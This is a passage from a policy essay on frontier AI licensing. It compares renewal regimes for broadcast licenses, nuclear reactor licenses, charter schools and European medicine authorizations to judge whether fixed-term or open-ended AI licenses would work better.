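Congress abolished the comparative renewal hearing in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The new standard is section 309(k) of the Communications Act, which govinfo, the federal government's online library of official documents, publishes in full. The FCC "shall grant" a renewal if it finds three things about the station's last license term:

- the station served "the public interest, convenience, and necessity";
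- the holder committed no serious violations of the Act or the FCC's rules;
- the holder committed no other violations that together amount to a pattern of abuse.

If a station fails this test, the FCC can still renew its license, with conditions or for a shorter term. To refuse renewal, it must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, then determine both that the station failed the test and that no mitigating factors justify a lesser penalty. It may not consider whether somebody else would serve the public better, and it can accept other applications for the channel only after it has refused renewal. With these rules, Congress enacted much of Pastore's 1969 plan.

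A mediocre station that follows the rules will normally have its license renewed. The applicant formally bears the burden of proof if there is a hearing, but the standard leaves the FCC little to examine. "The public interest" is the vaguest of the three conditions for renewal and gives the FCC the most room to refuse a station that has broken no specific rule.

This test would suit frontier models badly because it is based on the license holder's past conduct. Suppose a developer follows every rule for two years, but in the last month researchers discover that its model can help a novice make a nerve agent. An AI statute that copied section 309(k) could oblige the regulator to renew the license, unless officials stretched "the public interest" to cover the new danger. The regulator would also lose the option of refusing renewal without accusing the developer of misconduct.

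### What the small number of refusals shows

From its founding in 1934 until 1969, the FCC never replaced a license holder with a rival in a comparative renewal. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit said this had still never happened to a television station, evidently treating WHDH as a special case. Revocation was also rare. The first television station to have its license revoked was WPST-TV in Miami, which went off the air in November 1961, some 20 years after commercial television began.

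The United States had close to 700 commercial television stations in 1970, so more than 200 licenses would have come up for renewal in a typical year. In the year after the FCC's policy statement, none of the licenses up for renewal attracted a competing application. These figures exclude small radio stations, some of which lost their licenses for fraud or for lying to the FCC. They also exclude WLBT, whose license a court took away after the FCC had renewed it twice.

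The FCC may have refused few renewals because most stations behaved well, either on their own or because they feared losing their licenses. The FCC seems to have believed that the threat had some effect, since it had a rule against improving service just before renewal. But renewal could equally have been a formality. Challenges stopped after January 1970, which supports that explanation. Stations cannot all have improved within weeks of a policy statement, so challengers had probably concluded that they would lose. However, WHDH may have encouraged an unusual number of challenges in 1969, so part of the drop could have been a return to normal.

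The refusal rate alone does not show which explanation is right. To find out whether its renewal reviews made a difference, an AI regulator would also have to record how many developers withdrew an application, retired a model early, or fixed a safety problem because a review was coming. If it renewed all 50 licenses it reviewed but required important repairs in 15 cases, the reviews would be useful, though the public would have reason to doubt them if they changed nothing.

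### Nixon and the *Washington Post*

An official can use a pending renewal to pressure a license holder without refusing the renewal. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon told aides on tape that the paper would have "damnable" problems because it had television licenses to renew. Within months, rivals filed four competing applications for the licenses of the company's two Florida stations, in Jacksonville and Miami. Several of the applicants had ties to Nixon.

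The company kept both stations, but its share price fell sharply. Its publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in her memoir that defending the licenses took two and a half years and cost well over a million dollars. Nobody has proved that the White House organized the challenges. Any private group could impose that expense on the *Post* through a comparative hearing, with or without White House involvement. Section 309(k) has since removed that option, though opponents of a station can still ask the FCC to refuse renewal.

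### The early renewal of ABC's stations

In 2026 the FCC instead required early renewal. On April 28 it ordered Disney's ABC network to file renewal applications within 30 days for all eight of its television stations, whose licenses were due for renewal between 2028 and 2031. President Trump had repeatedly called for ABC to lose its licenses. The day before the order, he had attacked a sketch in which ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel joked that the first lady had the glow of "an expectant widow."

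The FCC gave other reasons. It had been investigating since 2025 whether Disney discriminated by race or gender in hiring, promotion and pay as part of its diversity policies. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) reported that the agency relied on a rule that lets it demand an early application when one is essential to an investigation. It also wanted to check whether the stations had served the public interest. FCC chairman Brendan Carr called Disney's earlier answers to investigators "disingenuous, deficient and improper," according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABC files applications 'under protest' for early renewal of TV station licenses* (2026).

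ABC filed the applications under protest. Its New York station wrote that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than five decades, and had never demanded one from all of a network's stations at once. According to TV Tech's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'*, the station also said the company had already given investigators more than 11,000 pages of documents. The station argued that the demand's only plausible purpose was to punish speech the government disliked. Patton (2026) reports in *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review* that more than 140,000 people and groups sent comments supporting the stations.

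Law360's *ABC Viewers Seek License Denials If Disney Cuts FCC Deal* reports that in June, media advocacy groups and ABC viewers asked the FCC to refuse the renewals if Disney made a deal to save them. They had reason to worry that Disney would give in. According to TV Tech, Verizon, Paramount, AT&T and other companies agreed to drop diversity programs to get mergers approved. Those approvals had nothing to do with how long a license lasts, so a longer license would not have protected these companies.

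Disney and ABC sued in August. On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington ordered the FCC to halt the early renewals while the case continues. CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses* reports that she thought ABC would probably show that the FCC had retaliated against it for protected speech. She counted at least 11 occasions when Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take ABC's licenses, and wrote that the mere risk of losing them was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness."

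She also found that the threat had changed what ABC broadcast before the FCC had refused any renewal. The network had livestreamed a presidential address in July and put Kimmel's interview with the political candidate James Talarico on YouTube instead of television, as Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses* reports. The FCC called the injunction "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and said it expected to win eventually. The judge declined to issue a broader order against threats, and the FCC can continue its other investigations.

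The early renewal also spared the FCC the burden of proof it would have borne under section 312(d) if it had tried to revoke ABC's licenses. Section 307(d) of the Act bars the FCC from granting a broadcast renewal more than 30 days before the license expires. Read literally, that rule would have kept the FCC from approving any of the eight applications until 2028, so ABC could have waited two years or more for a decision even if it had done nothing wrong.

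A fixed term is supposed to give the license holder some security until the end date, but a power to demand early renewal can take most of it away. An AI statute could rule out early renewals. A regulator with concerns mid-term would then have to use its powers to suspend, amend or revoke the license.

### From frequencies to models

The comparative hearing has no close equivalent in AI, since models do not compete for frequencies. An AI regulator would therefore avoid drawn-out contests like RKO's, but it would also lose the challenger with the strongest reason to find fault with the license holder. A rival broadcaster could spend years collecting evidence because it stood to win the channel. Competing AI developers might gain some customers if a model lost its license, but they would also be bound by any strict precedent they helped set.

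Outsiders could fill some of the gap, as the church and the residents did in Jackson. A law could let independent researchers or affected users contest a renewal and give them access to the developer's test results under confidentiality rules. WLBT's viewers could gather their evidence just by watching television, but challengers without access to test results could say little about a model's hidden dangers.

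Several of the pressures that favored broadcasters do not depend on scarce frequencies. AI companies also make large investments and lobby Congress, and a regulator may well trust a model with a two-year record more than a new one with only test results. A renewal expectancy could therefore develop for AI licenses too, especially if the license covers a whole company. It would have less time to develop for a model that its owner replaces within a year.

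Broadcast regulation also involves speech more directly than most AI licensing proposals do. The FCC has judged stations partly by their programs, and the "public interest" standard makes it easy to do so. A statute limited to dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks would give a regulator fewer excuses to punish a model's political answers. But the FCC's stated reason for calling in ABC's licenses was employment discrimination, which is unrelated to programming. Narrow criteria therefore help only if a court can examine whether the regulator's stated reason is the real one.

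ABC had unusually good evidence for that purpose because the president had made his threats in public. It could also rely on the First Amendment, since the government seemed to be punishing it for a joke. A developer would have neither advantage if an official privately pressed it for better terms on a government contract.

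## Reactor licenses: American terms and European periodic reviews

A nuclear reactor can run for 60 years or more. In that time its steel and concrete age, towns grow up around it, and engineers discover hazards that its designers missed. American reactor licenses expire, so owners must apply for renewal. Britain and France issue licenses with no end date but require a safety review about every ten years.

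### Why American licenses last 40 years

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows commercial reactor licenses of up to 40 years, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can renew. According to the NRC, Congress modeled the renewable licenses on those in the Communications Act of 1934. It chose 40 years because electricity customers typically paid off a power plant over that period. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Renewal* states that antitrust concerns also influenced the choice and that technological limits did not.

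A term that long largely avoids the hold-up problem, since an owner will normally have recovered its investment before it has to ask for more time. But engineers then designed some equipment on the assumption that it would run for 40 years, even though that figure had been chosen for financial reasons. Similarly, if legislators picked a two-year term for AI licenses for political reasons, developers might test their models only for risks likely to appear within two years.

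### What the owner must show

The NRC wrote its first renewal rule, Part 54 of its regulations, in 1991. The rule covered every form of aging unique to the renewal period. When the NRC tried the rule on pilot plants, it found that maintenance programs already dealt with many aging effects during the first 40 years, and that the rule gave owners too little credit for those programs. The NRC narrowed the review in 1995, partly to make it more efficient and predictable.

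An applicant now has four main tasks:

1. It lists the equipment whose failure could affect safety.
2. From that list, it picks out the passive, long-lived parts, such as the reactor vessel, pipes and steam generators. It then shows how it will control the effects of aging on them during the extra 20 years.
3. It finds the design calculations that assumed a certain length of operation. It must show that they hold for the longer period, or else put the affected equipment under an aging program.
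4. It assesses the environmental effects of running the plant for another 20 years.

The calculations matter for the reactor vessel, for example, because neutrons from the fuel slowly make its steel brittle. The designers estimated how brittle the steel would be after 40 years, and the owner has to work out whether it will still be tough enough after 60.

The NRC leaves motors, diesel generators, batteries and other active equipment to its ongoing oversight, as Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Updating Licensees' Renewal Process* (2013) explains. Workers can test a diesel generator every month and will notice if it fails to start, but a crack inside a concrete wall can grow for years before anyone sees it.

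Preparing for renewal has exposed serious problems. The owner of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts planned to be among the first to apply, but shut the plant in 1991 because of questions about its brittle reactor vessel, and then closed it permanently. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, the owner found that a chemical reaction was slowly cracking the concrete. The NRC renewed Seabrook's license in 2019, almost nine years after the owner applied, and the owner now monitors the cracks.

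### What the review takes for granted

Each plant has a licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments that apply to it. These change as the NRC issues new rules and the owner modifies the plant. Part 54 rests on the principle that, apart from aging and a few other issues, everyday regulation already keeps every licensing basis safe enough. At renewal, the NRC therefore carries the licensing basis forward without considering whether it would approve the same plant today.

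This leaves out much of what worries a plant's neighbors, including security, emergency plans, and the earthquakes and floods the plant must withstand, all of which are part of the licensing basis. If geologists discovered a new fault nearby, the NRC could act on it, but outside the renewal. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, for example, it told the operators of all American plants to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards, whether or not their licenses were up for renewal.

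Opponents face the same limits. Anyone a renewal may harm can request a hearing before a licensing board, but the board will hear only disputes about aging and some environmental effects. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, citizens' groups got a hearing on how often the owner should measure corrosion in the steel shell around the reactor, and lost. The state could not get a hearing on whether the plant would survive an aircraft attack. The NRC renewed the license in April 2009, one day before it would have expired.

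Environmental disputes are narrow too, because the NRC studies many effects once, for all plants. In July 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the agency's use of a generic analysis of severe accidents (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*).

The Indian Point nuclear plant was in Westchester County, New York, about 35 miles from Manhattan. In 2005 the county's executive, Andrew Spano, asked the NRC to start renewing a license only if the plant met the standards for a new one, including those on nearby population and evacuation. The NRC refused because it considered those matters part of its everyday regulation.

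The backfit rule limits everyday regulation. To make an existing plant go beyond its current requirements, the NRC must normally show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and is worth the cost. It can skip the cost test if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or if the plant is breaking an existing rule. After Fukushima, NRC staff recommended requiring filters at 31 American reactors to trap radioactive material if operators had to vent steam in an accident. They estimated that the filters would cost more than their measurable benefits were worth, but thought other factors justified them. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015.

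An American reactor owner has to prove that it can manage aging, but the NRC usually has to justify requiring any other improvement. An AI statute could unintentionally divide the burden the same way if its renewal criteria covered only a few topics, because the regulator would then have to make the case for everything else.

### A hundred renewals and no refusals

In April 2026 the NRC renewed the two licenses of the Diablo Canyon plant in California, bringing the number of reactors with renewed licenses to 100 (NRC, 2026). The NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* lists no refusals. Owners withdrew two applications, one for Crystal River 3 in Florida, where repairs had cracked the concrete containment building, and an earlier one for Diablo Canyon.

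The absence of refusals is weak evidence that the review is easy. Renewal is voluntary, so an owner who expects to fail, or to spend too much on repairs, can choose not to apply. The NRC also publishes a long catalog of aging problems and the programs it will accept for managing them, so owners know in advance what it expects. When an application falls short, the NRC asks for more information. Even so, a regulator that has approved 100 reactors in a row would find its first refusal very hard to defend politically.

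More of these plants closed because of market conditions than because of regulators' decisions. By January 2022, nine reactors with renewed licenses had shut down, and most of their owners blamed low electricity prices.

The median first renewal took about 25 months, according to the dates in the NRC's list. The quickest took less than 17 months, and the slowest, at Indian Point, took more than 11 years.

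Many owners have since renewed a second time, which lets a reactor run for 80 years. The NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* recorded 23 such reactors in May 2026, and World Nuclear News' *Georgia nuclear power plant cleared for 80-year operating life* (2026) reported that the NRC had cleared two more at the Hatch plant in Georgia by mid-June. The NRC approved 16 of the 25 in 18 months, according to Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses* (2026). The NRC's *Renewing Nuclear Power Plant Operating Licenses* (2024) notes that the law does not limit the number of renewals.

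### Indian Point: five years past the end date

The NRC has its own version of administrative continuation. If an owner applies for renewal at least five years before a plant's license expires, the plant can keep running until the NRC decides. An owner who applies later may have to shut the plant down.

Entergy, which owned Indian Point, applied in April 2007 to renew the licenses for two reactors, which were due to expire in September 2013 and December 2015. New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper fought the renewal over aging equipment and the effects of an accident so close to New York City. A 2012 court ruling on nuclear waste, in a case that New York had helped bring, also led the NRC to stop issuing final licensing decisions for about two years. The NRC didn't renew the licenses until September 2018, so the first reactor ran for almost five years after its original end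 date and the second for nearly three.

The long dispute still helped the plant's opponents. In January 2017 Entergy agreed to close both reactors by 2021, and New York and Riverkeeper agreed to drop their challenges. The renewed licenses ran only to 2024 and 2025. Entergy said it was closing the reactors mainly because of low electricity prices, so the challenges may have mattered less than New York claimed.

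The NRC has also relaxed the five-year rule. Diablo Canyon's owner withdrew its first renewal application in 2018 because it planned to close the plant. After California decided to keep the plant open, the NRC granted an exemption in March 2023. The owner reapplied that November, a year before the first of the two reactors' licenses was due to expire. Both reactors were still running after their licenses' original end dates, and the NRC renewed the licenses in 2026. An AI regulator might grant similar exemptions for widely used models.

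### Turkey Point: a renewal undone and restored

In December 2019 the Turkey Point plant in Florida became the first in the United States to get permission to run for 80 years. Environmental groups argued that the NRC had relied on a generic environmental study that didn't cover second renewals. The commission at first rejected this argument but accepted it in February 2022, after its membership had changed.

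The NRC later described this as a switch from a "holistic" reading of its regulations to the plain wording of a single paragraph. The ruling disrupted the second renewals that the agency had already issued for Turkey Point and for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and it delayed applications from several other plants.

The NRC let Turkey Point's reactors keep running while its staff redid the environmental work. Their first renewals ran until 2032 and 2033, so the NRC reset the licenses to expire in those years. It restored the extra 20 years in 2024 (Florida Power & Light, *NRC Authorizes FPL's St. Lucie Nuclear Plant to Operate*, 2026). Because the owner had applied so early, the NRC could correct a legal mistake without shutting the reactors down.

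Early applications have a drawback, however, because the NRC must judge the evidence long before the new term begins. In April 2026 it approved a second renewal, covering 2043 to 2063, for one reactor at the St. Lucie plant. The rules let owners apply up to 20 years before a license expires. Critics once petitioned the NRC to cut this to ten years, arguing that the rule predated big changes in how the agency supervised plants and in who owned them. The NRC kept the 20-year limit.

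### Faster reviews and longer terms

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order set a one-year deadline for decisions on keeping existing reactors running. In April 2026 the NRC renewed the license of the Robinson plant in South Carolina for a second time, after a review of just under 13 months that the NRC (2026) called the fastest renewal review in its history.

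The NRC has also tightened the schedule for hearings. Under a rule published in November 2026, renewals will generally follow a track meant for cases with a 12-month review, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Opponents must identify the legal requirement behind each objection and say whether the application leaves something out or gets something wrong. The NRC dropped a proposal that would have made them argue their whole case before a board decided whether to hear it. The rule applies to proceedings announced from December 3, 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

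According to the NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the order also directed the agency to reconsider how long renewed licenses should last and to "extend that period as appropriate." In response, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to allow renewals of up to 40 years, so a reactor with a 60-year license could get permission to run until it was 100. The proposal would also let owners apply for renewal as early as they liked. The NRC argued that owners were finding and fixing aging problems promptly, and it hoped to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

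The NRC had considered 40-year renewals before but stopped in July 2021, according to Nuclear News' *NRC discontinues consideration of 40-year license renewals* (2021). The president's instructions changed between 2021 and 2026, though reactors changed little. Supporters of fixed terms for AI should expect similar pressure for longer terms once companies depend on the licenses.

Other American nuclear permissions are getting longer or losing their end dates altogether:

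- The NRC extended the life of reactor design certifications from 15 years to 40, in *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025).
- It removed the end dates from the licenses of most research reactors, in *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024). The operators must instead update their safety reports every five years.
- It has proposed removing the 20-year limit on early site permits, which approve a location before anyone applies to build there.

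Under the proposal on early site permits, a company could hold a permit indefinitely, but after 20 years the NRC would stop treating time-sensitive information, such as population and earthquake data, as settled unless the company updated it. An AI regulator could treat test results the same way, so that a developer could keep its license but not rely forever on a test from 2027.

### Open-ended licenses in Britain and France

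Britain licenses nuclear sites indefinitely. License Condition 15, which is in every site license, requires the holder to review and reassess its safety case periodically and systematically. By convention, the holder carries out a full review every ten years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the result and can require improvements.

A British license never expires, but the operator also needs the ONR's consent to restart a reactor after each regular maintenance shutdown, usually every two or three years. At Hunterston B in Scotland, inspections in 2018 found more cracks than expected in the graphite bricks of one reactor's core. The operator, EDF, couldn't restart that reactor until August 2020, and then only for a limited period. It closed the plant in January 2022, earlier than planned.

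France authorizes reactors without an end date too, but its law requires a review every ten years. The operator must check that the plant still meets the rules that apply to it, then look for ways to make it safer based on newer standards and experience elsewhere. The nuclear safety authority decides what the operator must do to keep the plant running and can suspend a reactor that poses a serious and immediate risk.

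The French review of the country's 32 oldest operating reactors has been expensive. The reactors were nearly 40 years old, and the authority wanted them to be nearly as safe as the EPR, a much newer design. In February 2021 it told EDF, which also runs the French plants, to make major changes, including adding emergency cooling equipment and a way to spread and cool molten fuel so that it wouldn't burn through the concrete base. In 2020 EDF had already raised the budget for its wider refurbishment program from €45 billion to €49.4 billion, largely because of work it expected the review to require.

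Such reviews can be slow. Tricastin 1, the first of these reactors to be reviewed, had its ten-yearly inspection in 2019 but got its final decision only in August 2023. EDF could also spread some of the work over several years while the reactors kept running. The authority can fine an operator for missing a deadline, but it would be reluctant to shut dozens of reactors that supply much of France's electricity.

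The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps governments set nuclear safety standards, published a guide to these reviews in 2013. It recommends a review about every ten years, covering 14 subjects called safety factors. Reviewers check the plant against current standards on each factor, then judge the plant as a whole, since several small weaknesses can combine into a large one. The guide isn't binding, but a 2014 European Union directive requires reviews at least every ten years.

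| IAEA safety factors | Treatment in an American renewal |
|---|---|
| Aging | Main subject of the review, for passive, long-lived parts |
| Equipment qualification (proof that equipment would work in an accident) | Owner rechecks calculations that assumed a limited life |
| Actual condition of equipment | Owner considers it where it bears on aging |
| Plant design | NRC carries it forward |
| Accident analysis, risk estimates and hazards such as floods | NRC carries them forward, apart from some environmental analysis |
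| The plant's record, and lessons from other plants | Owner uses them to judge its aging programs |
| Management, procedures and human factors | NRC leaves them to everyday oversight |
| Emergency planning | NRC leaves it to everyday oversight |
| Radiation released to the environment | Separate environmental review |

### Why the NRC declined to copy Europe

The NRC has long maintained that it does continuously what European regulators do every ten years. It keeps inspectors at every plant, studies accidents around the world, and changes its rules when it finds a reason to. On this view, a compulsory review would mostly repeat work its staff had already done.

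Critics answer that continuous oversight mainly checks whether a plant meets its own requirements. Inspectors may confirm every week that a flood wall is as high as the license requires without anyone asking whether it should be higher. Under the backfit rule, the NRC must consider each proposed improvement separately, so nobody has to judge how an old plant as a whole compares with modern standards.

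The NRC's history gives these critics some support. In the late 1970s, its Systematic Evaluation Program compared ten older plants with its newer standards. Staff looked at 137 issues and found that 27 needed correction at one or more plants. Everyday regulation had evidently missed those problems or left them uncorrected. The NRC can reply that it fixed them and that its oversight has improved greatly since.

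The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a harder case for both sides. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years even though NRC inspectors worked at the plant. A review every ten years might have missed it too, because according to the plant's safety documents, the owner inspected for this sort of damage. Closer inspection of the plant would have helped more than another review of the documents.

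In 2010 a visiting IAEA team of foreign experts suggested, as a compromise, that the NRC at least study what other countries' reviews had found. This would catch design problems shared by many plants with little extra work, but it wouldn't reveal weaknesses specific to one American site.

The European review re-examines far more of the safety argument than an American renewal does. The American renewal has a stronger formal penalty, because an owner who fails loses permission to operate, but the NRC has never imposed it. France got more extensive safety improvements from reactors whose operating permission had no end date. This suggests that, for AI, the scope of a review and the power to order changes may matter more than whether the license expires.

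### What Germany paid to end its reactors' rights

Governments sometimes want to close plants that have passed their safety reviews. Germany originally licensed its reactors without end dates. In 2002, after negotiations with the power companies, parliament gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce, based on about 32 years of operation. A new government added an average of 12 years' worth in late 2010. The Fukushima accident happened three months later, and in August 2011 parliament ended the right to operate eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

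Three power companies, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, went to the Federal Constitutional Court. In December 2016 the court upheld most of the phase-out. It ruled that parliament hadn't expropriated the companies, and that it could take a stricter view of the risk after Fukushima even without new findings about German reactors. Parliament could also take back the 12 extra years without paying for them. But it had to make up for two kinds of loss:

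- electricity that parliament had promised in 2002 and that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce before their reactors closed;
- money that companies had invested in their plants between December 2010 and March 2011 because they trusted the extension.

Parliament's first attempt to fix the law failed, and in 2020 the court ordered it to try again. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received the most, €1.425 billion, and dropped a separate claim before an international tribunal.

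The German companies recovered money mainly because the government had made them specific promises, although the case is often read as a warning against open-ended licenses. The 2002 law had in effect replaced their open-ended rights with a limited allowance of electricity, and the court protected that allowance. A developer with a fixed-term license would have a similar claim if the government ended the license early. Germany would probably have paid less if it had never promised the allowance or had let the companies use it up.

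### Aging reactors and changing models

Reactor reviews can be 10 or 20 years apart because steel and concrete change slowly and engineers can measure how fast. An AI model's weights, however, stay the same until the developer changes them, so a copy from 2027 will work just as well in 2037.

The risk from a frontier AI model changes when people use the model in new ways, get around its safeguards or learn more about what it can do, and when a new model replaces it. Most of these correspond to changes in a reactor's use, hazards and safety analysis. An American license renewal largely carries those three over from the existing license.

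If legislators copied Part 54 for AI, the regulator would therefore study the part of the problem that changes least. A review modeled on the IAEA's guide would work better because it would compare the whole safety case with current knowledge. But it would have to be much quicker, since even the four-year wait for a decision on Tricastin 1 would be longer than most models stay in use.

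## What happened at renewal in schools, medicines, pesticides and discharge permits

Television stations and nuclear reactors almost never lost their licenses at renewal, but a count of refusals can't show whether an end date makes a regulator more likely to end a license. A better test would compare how often the same regulators end licenses at renewal and between renewals. American charter schools come closest to allowing that comparison. Other fields offer evidence on what happens when reviews run late, or when legislators decide that routine renewal is no longer worth the effort.

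### Charter schools at renewal and in mid-term

An American charter school receives public money and operates under a contract, its charter, with an authorizer. Most authorizers are school districts, and the rest include state agencies, universities and special boards. A charter typically lasts five years. The authorizer can refuse to renew it, or can revoke it mid-term, usually for persistently or extremely poor results. The National Association of Charter School Authorizers (NACSA) surveys authorizers and counts closures by non-renewal separately from closures by revocation, as its *2015 State of Charter Authorizing Report* (2017) explains.

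Between 2010 and 2016, an average of 8.9% of charter schools up for renewal closed each year, compared with 2.4% of those not up for renewal, according to NACSA's *State of Authorizing Report* (2022). Both figures cover authorizers with at least ten schools. A school was almost four times as likely to close in a year when its charter came up for renewal.

About half of all closures still happened mid-term, because most schools are not up for renewal in any given year. If authorizers oversaw 1,000 schools and a fifth of the charters came due each year, then at those rates about 18 of the 200 schools up for renewal would close, and about 19 of the other 800. The total of 37, or 3.7%, is close to the overall rate of nearly 3.8% that NACSA reported for the four years to 2015.

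The gap between 8.9% and 2.4% could overstate the effect of an end date. An authorizer worried about a school in the fourth year of its charter may wait for renewal, so a closure that would have happened anyway moves to the renewal year. At renewal, the authorizer also judges several years of results at once. Both would raise the closure rate at renewal without closing more schools in total.

But the gap could also understate the effect. Schools up for renewal have already survived several years, and some of the weakest new schools closed before reaching that point. Many mid-term closures also have little to do with the authorizer. NACSA's *Inside Charter Closings* explains that schools typically close outside renewal because of financial problems. Private schools have no charter to renew, and Harris and Martinez-Pabon (2022), in *Extreme Measures*, found that 2.9% of them closed each year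 from 2014 to 2018, compared with 5.1% of charter schools and 0.9% of traditional public schools. The mid-term rate for charter schools is close to the private-school rate, so ordinary business failure might explain most mid-term closures.

NACSA's rates do not adjust for a school's age, finances or results. A fair comparison would follow similar schools with and without a renewal coming up, which these figures do not do. The survey answers are also self-reported, as NACSA's *Data Collection and Reporting* notes.

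The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction lists 90 charters that ended and separates the state's decisions from the schools' own. Schools gave up 53 charters, the state revoked 22 and refused to renew 14, and another operator took over the last one. The state revoked charters more often than it refused to renew them. But some of the 53 schools may have given up their charters because they expected a refusal, and those closures would be partly a result of the renewal system.

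North Carolina's charter school rules also favor renewal. The state's review board can refuse renewal or grant a shorter term only on listed grounds, such as a school's failure to comply substantially with the law or its charter. The board approved 37 renewals in January 2026, according to EdNC's *Charter Review Board approves 37 charter renewals* (2026).

Utah's charter school contracts renewed automatically, which made them close to open-ended licenses. NACSA's *National Survey Shows Charter School Closure Rates Dropped in 2010-2011 School Year* (2012) reports that the state's charter board closed only one of its 75 schools in three years. Over the same period, the District of Columbia's board closed 12 schools while overseeing 98 campuses, and Denver closed six, almost 20% of its charter schools. NACSA attributed Utah's low rate partly to automatic renewal.

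This is the most direct evidence that compulsory decisions lead to more closures, but it is still weak. NACSA wanted authorizers to close more low-performing schools and chose its examples accordingly, and Utah's schools may have been better. The District's record also supports compulsory reviews during a charter's term rather than expiry dates. Its charters last 15 years, but its board has to review each school at least every five.

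Charter school authorizers have used the same renewal power very differently from year to year. The share of schools that closed at renewal fell from 12.6% in 2008–09 to 6.2% in 2010–11, then rose to 12.9% a year later, according to NACSA's *Key Findings from "The State of Charter School Authorizing 2012"* (2013). NACSA's *Just the Facts, in Abundance* (2014) reported a rate of nearly 12% in 2013. The rate was about 7% in 2015–16 and 1.6% in 2020–21, during the pandemic. Mid-term closures also fell in 2020–21, to 0.6%, so authorizers had not simply replaced closures at renewal with mid-term closures.

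An end date made authorizers decide whether to renew, but it didn't determine how strict they were. NACSA suggested that changes in state law, school quality, authorizers' practices and political pressure could all have contributed to the earlier decline. Authorizers also had more work, as the number of schools per full-time employee at large authorizers rose from 6.4 in 2010–11 to 10.6 in 2014–15. The share of large authorizers facing an appeal against a closure rose from 19% to 30% in 2014–15. An AI regulator whose licensees have far larger legal budgets than schools do should expect appeals too.

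Nobody has established how long a charter should last. NACSA (2026) found little research on whether shorter terms improve schools, or whether longer ones leave gaps that monitoring can't fill. NACSA has since studied renewal practices in Colorado, Florida, Indiana and Michigan. If researchers can't yet answer the question for charter schools, even with thousands of schools and standardized test scores to study, an AI regulator will have to choose its first term largely by judgment.

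Some states also force a decision with laws that automatically close schools whose academic results stay too low. NACSA listed these laws among the possible reasons mid-term closures rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 2.9% in 2015. Legislators could attach a similar trigger to an open-ended AI license, but they would need a test as widely accepted as a school exam, and no such test exists yet for frontier AI.

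### Medicines: one renewal, then none

European medicines law uses both kinds of license. A new medicine's authorization lasts five years. At least nine months before it ends, the company must submit an updated file on the medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness. Regulators then reassess whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. If they renew the authorization, it normally becomes valid indefinitely, but they can instead require one more five-year renewal if safety data justify it.

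An end date on a medicine's first license falls in the period when regulators know least about it. A company may have tested a new medicine on a few thousand people, so a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 would probably appear only after the medicine went on sale. After five years of wide use, regulators have much better evidence, so another fixed deadline adds less.

The rules are stricter for medicines that patients need before the evidence is complete. A conditional authorization lasts one year and comes with obligations, usually to finish certain trials. The company must apply for renewal each year and report its progress. If the company applies on time, the medicine can stay on sale while regulators decide. Once the company has supplied the missing data, regulators can convert the authorization into a standard one.

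Even yearly renewal rarely ended a medicine's conditional authorization at first. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency reviewed the system's first ten years and counted 30 conditional authorizations. Regulators had converted 11 to standard authorizations and had not revoked or suspended any. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and the other 17 were still conditional.

Regulators did later refuse some renewals. The cancer drug Blenrep received a conditional authorization in 2020, but a larger trial failed to confirm its benefit, and the European Commission refused to renew the authorization in early 2024. The refusal was easier to defend because everyone had known from the start what evidence the company had to provide. It also wasn't permanent for the drug as a whole, because the company later won approval for a different use, in combination with other medicines, based on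 new trials.

Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, took much longer. It received a one-year conditional authorization in 2014, and regulators renewed it repeatedly while the company tried to confirm that the drug worked. The agency's medicines committee recommended against renewal in September 2023, but the company asked for re-examinations and the Commission sent the question back to the committee. The authorization ended in March 2025, more than ten years after it was granted and 18 months after the committee first recommended against renewal. Patients' families had strongly opposed withdrawing one of the few available treatments.

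In their reform of medicines law, European legislators have decided to drop the routine five-year renewal. Authorizations will be valid indefinitely by default, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Regulators will still be able to demand a renewal for safety reasons. Labmate Online's *EMA welcomes agreement to revise pharmaceutical law in European Union* reports the agency's reason that routine renewals can create paperwork without a proportionate benefit to public health.

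That judgment deserves some weight because it comes from the agency that does the work, but a count of the refusals and new warnings that resulted from past renewals would be stronger evidence. The agency also has an interest in a lighter workload, because it is due to assess new medicines in 180 days instead of 210, and fewer renewals would help free staff for this.

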